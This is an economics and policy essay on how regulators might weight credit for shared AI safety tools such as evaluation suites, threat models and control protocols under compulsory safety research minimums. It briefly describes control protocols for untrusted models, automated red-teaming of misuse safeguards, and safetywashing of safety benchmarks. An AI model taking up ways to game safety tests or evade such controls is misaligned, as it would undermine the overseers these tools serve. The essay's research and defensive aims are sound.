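# Crediting shared safety tools and methods under AI safety research obligations

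## What a safety research obligation is and what could count towards it

A safety research obligation requires each developer of advanced AI to devote a minimum amount of money, computing power or staff time to research that makes AI systems safer. Proposals usually state the minimum as a share of either a company's research budget or its compute, the processing time on specialised chips used to train and run large AI models. No government appears to have imposed such an obligation, but there have been pledges, open statements and policy proposals, the earliest from 2023.

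Some versions of the obligation are pay-or-play rules, under which a developer either does the required work itself or pays a set sum instead. The regulator needs a single unit for counting very different sorts of work, so it uses credits. A developer earns credits for approved work and must hold enough of them at the end of the year. The credit weight is the number of credits earned per unit of spending. At a weight of 1, spending counts at cost, and at a weight of 1.5, $40 million of work counts as $60 million.

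A regulator might want to give different kinds of safety research different weights because some of it helps other firms much more than the rest does. Software that tests whether a model can break into a computer network is about as useful to a rival as to the firm that wrote it. This is model-agnostic work, or shared work for short. A month of checking whether one firm's new model is fit for release mostly helps that firm understand that model, and this is model-specific assurance. Both are safety research, and a flat minimum treats them alike.

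### From a pledge to a minimum share

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to superintelligence alignment, which means making sure that AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its makers intend. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, lists the pledge among the forerunners of today's proposals. Because the 20% applied only to compute secured by that date, the pledge would not grow as the company acquired more. If the company's compute doubled twice, the pledged amount would equal only 5% of the new total.

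A call for a minimum that would grow with the industry followed in October 2023, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened researchers from China and the West at Ditchley Park in England. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley published their joint statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories asked leading developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. They also called AI safety a global public good and wanted advances in it "shared widely", so the proposal linked a spending minimum to shared results from the start. Bengio and other co-authors repeated the one-third figure in 2024, this time for safety and ethical use together.

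Both of these were appeals to companies' goodwill. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, suggested figures for a compulsory version. The companies building the most capable models would have to use a minimum fraction of their compute for safety research and publish the results, or else donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at perhaps 5%, a level the group thinks tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it to make their models more capable. It could rise to something like 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

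The plan that proposes the 25% floor for safety would also reserve about 70% of compute for serving outside customers, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The floor is partly meant to slow development, because the group wants companies to use less compute for new models and the freed compute needs another use. An obligation meant only to fund research could be much smaller.

Other proposals from 2026 would slow capability research without requiring a minimum share for safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they divide their compute, have auditors verify the disclosure, and cap the share that goes to capability research. A company can satisfy a cap without doing any more safety work. In the paper's illustration, cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 19% raises the customers' share from 19%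 to 51%, while research without capability benefits goes from 4% to 11%. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer incentives to a fixed share. If automated AI research passes a danger threshold, they would reward companies for moving resources towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

Gan's paper offers some support for a fixed-share rule, even though little is known about what safety research will yield. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers, and a regulator moves more into safety. Within the fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing to a share before knowing how productive safety research will be loses little, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. That exception is a large one, since Gan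 also notes how hard it is to tell the two kinds of research apart. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when extra safety compute comes early and is taken from serving customers. But Gan assumed the 75% starting point, so the result is a poor guide to how much safety a real minimum would provide.

### What developers spend now

A 5% floor could demand a lot of companies or nothing, depending on what they already do. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and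 evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

Safety work made up about 12% of the research that AI itself carried out, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Infobae gives the same account, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven work.

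Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, with some reason. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also said some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so compute understates the effort. But one week in July is a small sample.

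Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, whereas the AI Futures Project's 5% is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company spends 4% of its total compute on research without capability benefits, which is about 6% of its research compute. A 5% floor would require such a company to do slightly more than it already does. A floor of one third of research spending would require Anthropic to devote more than five times its July share, if its spending and compute were proportional.

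*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure that OpenAI published in August 2026 for the extra compute its new monitoring needs. The figure measures compute used to run a safeguard, though it is easy to mistake for a safety research share, and its match with the 20% in the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. An obligation has to distinguish running safeguards from research, because a developer that could count its monitoring compute might meet a modest minimum without doing any research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from earlier in September, is a closer counterpart to Anthropic's post, but it covers how far coding agents have changed the work of OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic's safety share seems to be the only published figure of its kind. Anthropic has said that other developers could publish the same measurements, but it concedes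 that there is no standard method for making them.

### The law up to December 2026

Existing law requires developers to write plans, report incidents and, increasingly, submit to outside review, but none of these duties, as Tam describes them in *United States*, requires them to do research. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Tam also describes annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

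The European Union comes closest to a rule about resources. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which most leading developers have signed, expects signatories to give evaluators adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and to resource their risk management teams appropriately (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The Code does not specify a percentage. The resources must be adequate for assessing the signatory's own models, so the only resource duty now in force supports model-specific assurance and does not directly support shared tools.

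California's SB 53 offers an indirect route to a binding minimum. Kodama and Chen explain that the law makes the commitments in a developer's published framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that wrote a research share into its framework would presumably have to keep to it, at least until it revised the framework.

Three serious bills on the most capable AI models were under discussion in Congress by 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention no minimum for safety research in any of them. The SAFE draft comes closest, since it would let the federal Center for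 AI Standards and Innovation limit the inputs that a company puts into developing frontier models. Such a limit could hold down capability research, but it would not by itself require the company to put the savings into safety.

Proposals from outside Congress have the same gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists testing, safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protection, incident reports and registered outside evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November adds risk assessments before training and a possible waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. A House bill, H.R. 6402, does concern research money, but congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through Safe AI Research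 Grants* describes a programme of federal grants, which would place no obligation on developers.

### Evaluation suites, threat models and control protocols

Shared work mostly takes one of three forms. One is the evaluation suite, a set of tests, with the software to run and score them, that measures what a model can do or tends to do. It replaces impressions with a score that means the same thing for every model. CORE-Bench is a public example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis and check that the results match. CORE-Bench tests capability, but it clearly bears on safety too, because a model that can reproduce research is some way towards doing research on its own successors.

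CORE-Bench also shows how quickly a suite can become outdated. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, but fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, so researchers could no longer use it to distinguish between strong models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a similar problem with its set of long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could work on them for at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what METR can measure without writing new tasks. If a scheme gave credit only for creating a suite, its maintenance would depend on goodwill.

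A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and where someone could stop it. Developers use one to decide what to test for and what to guard. The EU's Code asks for a rudimentary version by requiring signatories to name the kinds of attacker that their security must keep out, including insiders and the model itself. The web version of the disclosure proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), contains a fuller public example for compute accounts. It lists seven ways a company could understate its capability research, such as using compute outside its own records or classifying capability work as something else. It covers both deception by executives and conspiracies among staff that the leadership doesn't know about, and proposes audit measures in response.

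Any regulator could take up that list, including one enforcing a safety research minimum. But the authors estimate that better auditing could only hold the error to about 6% under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error is larger than a 5% minimum.

Threat models are hard to credit under an obligation measured in compute, because writing one takes experts and time but hardly any chips. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need little computation as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to cap capability research. By the same reasoning, an excellent threat model would earn almost no credit towards a compute minimum, while a mediocre experiment on thousands of chips would earn a great deal. A scheme meant to reward all three forms of shared work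 therefore has to count money or staff time too.

A control protocol is a set of oversight rules for keeping the use of an AI system safe even if the system can't be trusted. It is meant for cases where a developer wants to use a model but testing has not settled whether the model would behave well when it matters. Every developer that uses AI agents inside its own company faces this situation, so a protocol that one developer has designed and tried out could save the others much of the work.

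### Assurance for one model, and projects that do both

Model-specific assurance is evidence and argument that one particular model, as trained and deployed, is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a large developer does this. A model must pass one safety review before employees use it and another before it is released. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its standards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, including METR, evaluate the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

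A company can learn something from a rival's safety tests of its own models, but it cannot substitute those results for its own. OpenAI's success in catching its model misbehaving is weak evidence about another company's monitoring and model. Such in-house testing is still indispensable, because a good public test protects nobody until someone runs it on the model about to be released.

A single project often yields both shared tools and findings about one developer's systems. METR's long tasks are a shared instrument, while the 16-hour result is a fact about Claude Mythos Preview. The two are harder to separate in a project described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company aimed to automate the search for weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse, and to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses through its bug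 bounty. It announced success in October 2026, after comparing the system with the bounties it had run against its own biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. The comparison provides assurance about Anthropic's defences, but the method might work on any developer's. The same people presumably built the system and ran the comparison with the same compute, and no budget line separates the shared part from the rest. The company also could not simply post a tool for defeating biological-weapons safeguards on the internet, however useful its rivals might find it.

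### Five developers with 100 credits each

In a hypothetical case, five developers of similar size, A to E, each owe 100 credits a year. At a weight of 1, each unit of spending earns one credit. A developer that falls short pays a set sum for every missing credit. Developer A has planned 60 units of safety work for the coming year and still has 40 units and one good team to assign.

The team could build and release an open evaluation suite that B, C, D and E could also run on their models. Or it could spend the same months on deeper tests of the new model A wants to launch, to find failures that A's usual checks would miss. Either project costs 40 units. With every weight at 1, either brings A to exactly 100 credits, so the obligation gives A no reason to prefer one.

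Suppose the regulator wants more suites and raises their weight to 1.5. A's 40 units of spending on the suite now earn 60 credits, so A needs only 40 more. It can cut its other safety work from 60 units to 40 and still meet the obligation, spending 80 units in total instead of 100. Developers B to E gain a test they did not pay for. But A still has not done the deeper tests of its own model, and the 20 units it cut may also have been tests of that model.

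## Why developers underproduce shared tools and how large a credit would correct it

Without an obligation, developer A would have little reason to build the open evaluation suite. Suppose the suite costs 40 units and is worth 10 to each of the five developers. Together they would gain 50, which is more than the cost, but A would pay 40 for a benefit of 10 if it built the suite alone. The same is true of B, C, D and E, so each does better by waiting for another developer to build it.

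Economists call this free-riding, and it is the usual problem with public goods. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues describe public goods as those that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. They expect markets to supply too little AI safety because a company bears the full cost of its precautions but cannot capture all the benefit. The economist Paul Samuelson stated the rule for the right amount in 1954. Spending on a public good should rise until the last dollar spent brings all users combined one dollar of benefit. A developer deciding alone stops much earlier, when the last dollar brings that developer one dollar of benefit.

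Copying a software suite costs almost nothing, so any number of developers can use it, but its maker can easily keep it private. A suite becomes a public good only when somebody releases it. The five developers can lose out on suites that nobody builds or that one of them builds and keeps private. Developer A could sell access to recover some of its costs, but any price high enough to recover a meaningful share might deter a developer that would have used the suite for free.

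*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, which a company must pay before it knows whether the work will produce anything. Trout suspects that these costs, together with the benefits that go to others who did not pay, lead to an undersupply of this research. The direct evidence is thin. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but it measures opinion and does not separate shared work from other safety research. Trout also recommends mandatory insurance as a remedy and works for a company that insures AI risks.

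*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related setting in which the shortfall can be calculated. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training improves the model for all of them, while each firm's additional training helps only that firm. The firms bargain with the provider over fees, so the provider captures only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has training data that carries over only moderately well to the firms' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the model). By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. Competition leads the firms to invest more in their own safety training than would maximise that profit.

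In Tsoy's model, the market produces too little work that helps everyone and, by the industry's own standard, too much that helps one firm. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, but not catastrophes. It also assumes the provider is paid, whereas A would earn no fees from an open suite, so the shortfall in free tools could well be larger than in the model.

Developers can free-ride on each other even when no one publishes a tool. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose systems carry related risks, so each can learn about the safety of its own system from the other's launch. If testing before launch is imprecise, a firm may wait for its rival to launch first. More precise testing removes much of the reason to wait, but the advantage of being first can then push both firms to launch too early. A good shared test would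 reduce this free-riding but might not stop firms from launching too early.

### Why some tools come out anyway

Developers do publish some safety work that rivals can use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary. Sharing a tool can benefit its maker. A respected test suite improves a company's standing with customers and officials and helps it recruit researchers who want others to read their work. If a regulator adopts the suite as a standard, its maker has helped to define the test and already knows how its own models score.

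Developers also have less reason to withhold safety findings than capability findings. If developer A's model cannot do a job and developer B's can, the customer moves to B. But if A's model does serious harm, B will struggle to prove that its own model is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. B therefore benefits when A's models behave well. This reasoning fails where customers can easily compare models, for instance on how often they refuse reasonable requests or make things up. Trout expects a company that solved the problem of fabricated answers to gain a substantial competitive advantage. Such a company has a strong reason to do the work, but also a good reason to keep the method to itself.

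A developer may also be big enough to pay for a tool by itself. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a developer that expected to gain 45 from a suite costing 40 would be in the same position.

These private returns favour some tools over others. Launching a suite of tests attracts much more attention than replacing its outdated questions two years later. A company that hopes to influence standards will prefer tests on which its own models do well. The tools that companies release for free are therefore a poor guide to which tools other developers need most.

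### What a binding minimum changes

Now suppose A has an obligation of 100 credits, and every kind of work has a weight of 1. A has to spend the 40 units either way, so it compares the suite with the other work it would give up to build it. Suppose that work is deeper tests of A's own model, which would be worth 20 to A. The suite is worth 10 to A, so A runs the tests, although the five developers together would have gained 50 from the suite.

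Without the obligation, A would have lost 30 by building the suite, but it now loses only 10 compared with the next best use of the money. If every developer meets its minimum, free-riding can no longer reduce total spending, but it still shifts spending towards work that benefits the developer doing it.

This holds only if the minimum applies to each developer separately. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that makes a general-purpose model and specialists that adapt it. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialists alone, the final product can become less safe than with no regulation, because the original developer can count on the specialists to reach the standard and cuts its own effort. Standards for both can prevent this and even leave both better off. Tsoy finds no such backfiring under different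 assumptions about costs and competition, so the result depends on the details of the market. The mechanism is still a reason to prevent A from meeting its obligation with B's work.

Requiring a fixed amount of safety spending also does not guarantee a fixed amount of safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the work on allocating compute, models three labs competing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any one of them would wipe out the value of all three, but each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. In the model, raising the compulsory safety share from 5% of compute to 10% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%, and raising it to 25% lowers the probability to 53.6%. The labs respond by racing harder, increasing capability research from 50% of their compute to 59%, and then to 75%.

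At that last setting, safety and capability research take up all the compute and customers get none, which no real company would accept. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, which probably exaggerates the size of the response. The direction of the response is plausible. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. A binding minimum protects the safety budget from that pressure, but developers can still use the rest of their resources to speed up.

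### The weight that corrects the mix

A credit weight above 1 can close the remaining gap. Suppose, as before, that A's work on its own model returns half of what A spends on it. At a weight of 1.8, the 40 units that A spends on the suite earn 72 credits, which is 32 more than the tests would have earned, so A can drop 32 units of other work. This saves 32 and loses benefits worth 16, and the net gain of 16 more than covers the 10 that A gave up by choosing the suite.

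A weight of 1.5 would have been just enough for A to choose this suite. At that weight, though, A would turn down a suite worth 6 to each developer, even though the five would gain 30 from it and only 20 from A's deeper tests. At 1.8, A accepts any suite worth at least 4 to itself, which means at least 20 to the five together. That equals the value of the deeper tests, so at 1.8 A's choice matches the developers' joint interest.

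To get the general formula, let x be a developer's spending on shared work and y its spending on own-model work. Its private benefits are b(x) and v(y), measured in money, and each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The developer chooses x and y to make b(x) + v(y) − x − y as large as possible while earning enough credits:

wx + y ≥ 100

Here w is the credit weight for shared work, and λ, the shadow cost of the obligation, is what the developer would gain if it owed one credit less. One more unit of own-model work costs 1, brings the developer a benefit of v′, and earns a credit worth λ. The developer keeps spending until the benefit plus the credit equals the cost, so v′ = 1 − λ. One more unit of shared work also costs 1, but it brings a benefit of b′ and earns w credits, so b′ = 1 − wλ.

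With n identical developers, the last unit of shared work is worth b′ to each of them and n·b′ to all of them. The last unit of own-model work is worth v′ to one developer. The mix is efficient when n·b′ = v′, which is Samuelson's rule for a budget of fixed size. Substituting the two earlier results gives n(1 − wλ) = 1 − λ, and therefore:

w = (n − 1 + λ) / (nλ)

For five developers, the weight is 1.8 if λ is 0.5 and 1.2 if λ is 0.8. Work useful to all five would count five times only if λ were as low as one sixth. The number of developers matters little. At λ = 0.5, the weight is 1.67 for three developers and 1.9 for ten, and it never reaches 2 however many there are.

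The strictness of the obligation matters much more. A demanding minimum makes a developer do work on its own models that it hardly values, so a small bonus is enough to make it switch to shared tools. A weak minimum requires a larger bonus, and the formula gives very large weights as λ approaches zero. If a developer already does more than the law requires, λ is zero and no weight will change its behavior, because it has no use for extra credits. That could easily happen with a floor of 5% of all compute, whereas a floor of one third of research spending would probably be demanding enough that a modest bonus would work.

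A regulator cannot observe λ directly, but a pay-or-play rule, under which developers pay a set sum for each missing credit, would help it estimate λ. No developer will do work that costs it more per credit, after private benefits, than that sum, so λ cannot exceed it. If a developer does some work and pays for the remaining credits, λ equals the sum. For example, at a payment of 0.5 per missing credit, a developer that pays for a few of its 100 credits has a shadow cost of 0.5.

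### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that each rival gains as much from a shared tool as its maker does. If the four rivals gain only half as much, the tool is worth three times its private value instead of five, and the weight at λ = 0.5 drops from 1.8 to 1.67. If they gain a quarter as much, it drops to 1.5. Measuring spillovers is a separate problem, but errors in measuring them therefore change the weight only moderately.

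Differences between developers have a larger effect on the weight needed. A developer with a shadow cost of 0.3 would need a weight of 2.87, while one with a shadow cost of 0.8 would need 1.2, so no single weight is right for both. If developers can trade credits, or if they all pay the same fixed amount for their last few credits, their shadow costs move towards a common price and one weight can work for all of them. Even then, developers may benefit unequally from a particular tool, since a control protocol for AI agents, for example, doesn't help a company that doesn't use agents.

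The assumption about outsiders is the most doubtful. The formula counts only what the developers gain, on the basis that people outside the industry benefit equally from a unit of either kind of work. Suppose instead that a unit of own-model work is worth g more to the public than a unit of shared work. The weight becomes:

w = (n − 1 + λ − g) / (nλ)

With five developers, the premium disappears when g reaches 2 if λ = 0.5, and when g reaches only 0.8 if λ = 0.8. Above those values, shared work should earn less than its cost. Gaps of that size are plausible because most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm work for none of the five developers. A deeper test that stops A from releasing a dangerous model could be worth far more to the public than to A. But a suite that leads B, C, D and E to catch such models could be worth even more, which would make g negative and the right weight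 higher than 1.8. The case for a premium depends on which of these possibilities is closer to the truth, and the models of spillovers between firms do not settle that.

### Why a multiplier shrinks the obligation

Even a correct weight lowers total spending, as the weight of 1.5 did for developer A. A weight of 1.8 lowers it further. A developer that puts 40 units into shared work then owes only 28 more credits, so it spends 68 units instead of 100. Across the five developers, spending falls from 500 units to 340, while the official accounts still show 500 credits.

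An invented example shows how large the resulting loss can be. Let b(x) = 4 ln x and v(y) = 14 ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer facing a weight of 1.8 then chooses exactly 40 units of shared work and 28 of its own. The last column gives the total gain to all five developers from one developer's work, before costs.

| Rule | Shared work | Own-model work | Total spent | Gain to the five |
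|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obligation | 4 | 14 | 18 | 65 |
| 100 credits, weight 1 | 22 | 78 | 100 | 123 |
| 100 credits, weight 1.8 | 40 | 28 | 68 | 120 |
| 132 credits, weight 1.8 | 57 | 29 | 86 | 128 |
| 124 credits, weight 1.41 | 59 | 41 | 100 | 134 |

Moving from a flat rule to a weight of 1.8 corrects the mix, but it reduces spending so much that the five developers gain slightly less than before, though they do save the money. The obligation was meant to make them spend more on safety than suits them, for everyone else's benefit, and the multiplier cuts that spending by a third.

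Raising the obligation to 132 credits while keeping the weight at 1.8 would not produce 40 units of shared work and 60 units of own-model work, even though that mix earns 132 credits. Shared work is now the cheaper way to earn credits, so the developer puts nearly all the extra spending there, and own-model work rises only from 28 units to 29. To get back to 100 units of spending with an efficient mix, the regulator has to raise the obligation to about 124 credits and lower the weight to about 1.41. The weight has to fall because a larger obligation raises the shadow cost, and the efficient weight is smaller when the shadow cost is higher.

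The European Union has used a multiplier of this kind for cars. The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars registered each year, so some can exceed the limit if others stay below it. According to Germany's environment ministry, the first limit, 130 grams per kilometre, dates from 2012, after a voluntary commitment by carmakers failed. The limit fell to 95 grams in 2020, and the lower limit applied in full from 2021.

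Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) provided for "super-credits", which counted a car emitting less than 50 grams of CO2 per kilometre as two cars in 2020, 1.67 in 2021, 1.33 in 2022 and one from 2023. Suppose a carmaker with a limit of 95 grams sells 95 petrol cars emitting 104 grams each and five electric cars emitting none. Its true average is 98.8 grams, which exceeds the limit. Counting each electric car twice lowers the official average to 94.1 grams, so the carmaker complies.

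Legislators contained the dilution by shrinking the multiplier every year until it no longer applied. They also barred manufacturers from using it to lower their averages by more than 7.5 grams over the three years combined, about 8% of the 95-gram limit. Developer A's weight of 1.8 has no phase-out or cap, and it cuts real spending by 32%. These figures don't show whether super-credits put more electric cars on the road, since sales also depended on prices, subsidies and the tightening limit itself.

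### Five developers and one tool

The formula treats each developer's shared work as adding to everybody else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods often do not add up this way. If several laboratories look for a cure for the same disease, patients benefit from the best cure and have little use for the others. If several landowners each maintain a stretch of the dyke around an island, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Economists call the cure a best-shot good and the dyke a weakest-link good.

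An evaluation suite for one particular danger is more like the cure, in that it mostly needs to be built only once. Suppose the weight of 1.8 persuades all five developers to build the same suite. Together they spend 200 units on it, earn 360 credits, and drop 160 units of other work. The result is one suite that everyone uses and four that hardly anyone needs. The premium has overcome free-riding but caused duplication, and the industry may be worse off than under a flat rule.

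A joint project would avoid this. If the five split the cost of a single suite, each would pay 8 units for something worth 10 to it, and none would need a bonus as long as all of them took part. Trout makes a similar case for an insurer owned by the AI companies it covers, arguing that a government that forced them to join would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. A regulator that prefers individual projects could ask developers to register their plans in advance, and could give the bonus for only one suite per danger.

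Some duplication is useful. Suites lose their usefulness over time, as CORE-Bench did, and an industry with several of them depends less on any one. Developers also find it harder to train their models to pass five different tests than to pass one. Separately developed threat models complement each other more than suites do, because each team may think of a route to disaster that the other missed.

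Using the tools is more like maintaining the dyke, because one careless developer can cause an accident that harms everybody, however thorough the other four have been. Trout describes how American nuclear operators learned this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. The operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other" and set up a joint institute to inspect plants and collect good practice, while the federal regulator had the power to revoke licences. In Gan's model of the AI race, dangers add up across labs, so the total risk does not depend only on the weakest one. Even in that model, one lab that slows to the ideal pace on its own achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together.

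Developer E therefore has to run A's suite too. A better suite makes testing cheaper for E, but a premium on shared work gives E a reason to build yet another suite instead. At a weight of 1.8, every 10 units E spends on building another suite earns 18 credits, while spending the same amount on running A's suite on its own model earns 10.

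## Deciding which work qualifies, and what publication can settle

A premium on shared work also raises the reward for passing off other work as shared safety research. Suppose developer A spends 40 units to make its models follow long instructions more reliably. Customers want this, so A would pay for it even without the obligation. If the regulator accepts the project as shared work at a weight of 1.8, A earns 72 credits. At a shadow cost of 0.5, these are worth 36 units to A, almost the whole cost of the project, even though nobody has done any more safety research.

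A could make the claim without lying. A model that follows instructions more reliably makes fewer dangerous mistakes and is also a better product. The same was true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on what AI companies leave unpublished, recounts that researchers intended it as an alignment technique and that it went on to make chatbots profitable. A also knows far better than the regulator how much its next model will gain from a project.

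Definitions of AI safety don't help much in deciding which work qualifies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field, and proposes including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A regulator awarding credits cannot observe a project's aim, and every applicant would claim to have this one. The definition may still be a sensible way to mark out a discipline.

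### Why test scores cannot decide

Rewarding whatever raises a model's score on safety tests would be a poor way for a regulator to decide which work qualifies, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then measured how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score, using a correlation that runs from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

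| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | The model copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 82% |
| MT-Bench | AI judges like the model's answers in conversation | 79% |
| Human Jailbreaks | The model resists known tricks for extracting harmful answers | −31% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | The model lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

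For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. About half of the safety tests correlated closely with general capability. A developer could raise its scores on ANLI and MT-Bench just by training a larger model, and then announce the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They asked the makers of new safety tests to report each test's correlation with capability.

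Their models are now more than two years old, but later work has found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) measured something separate. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models differently, and whether two tests both used an AI judge predicted their agreement better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. This disagreement is the bigger problem for a credit scheme, because a developer free to choose its own test could pick one that has the right label and makes its model look good.

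Even a safety test's correlation with capability depends on how the test is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. When the score averaged the model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, it correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test. When the score was only the share of safe records labelled correctly, the correlation fell to 0.16. R-Judge's official score had a different flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

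Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between two of the tests (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). A regulator overseeing five developers could easily see a trade-off that isn't there.

Despite this evidence, someone who builds a test that tracks capability can still deserve credit. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so more capable models should be expected to look less safe on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. A rule that admitted only tests unrelated to capability would exclude tests for dangerous capabilities, which are among the most useful tools developers could share. The evidence does count against giving A credit whenever its own model's safety score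 goes up.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum for safety compute and hopes to make this classification unnecessary by having companies publish the results of everything they run on it. Companies would also publish the code, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal how their models are built.

Researchers who wanted to withhold more would apply to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have full access to the records of the work and instructions to ensure that any capability progress was made public. The regulator would adjust these rules before raising the minimum from its initial level of about 5%. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot at 5–20% because nobody has yet worked out the details of the publication rules.

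Requiring publication reduces a developer's incentive to pass off capability work as safety research. Suppose that better instruction-following is worth 60 to developer A if no one else has it, but only 10 once all five developers have it, because customers can then get it anywhere. A has 40 units of compute to use for its obligation, and deeper tests of its own model would be worth 20 to it. A will do the capability work and call it safety research if it can keep the results secret, but will run the tests if it has to publish. In effect, the rule turns capability research into a public good, so the same free-riding that leaves the industry short of shared safety tools discourages A from using its safety compute to improve its products.

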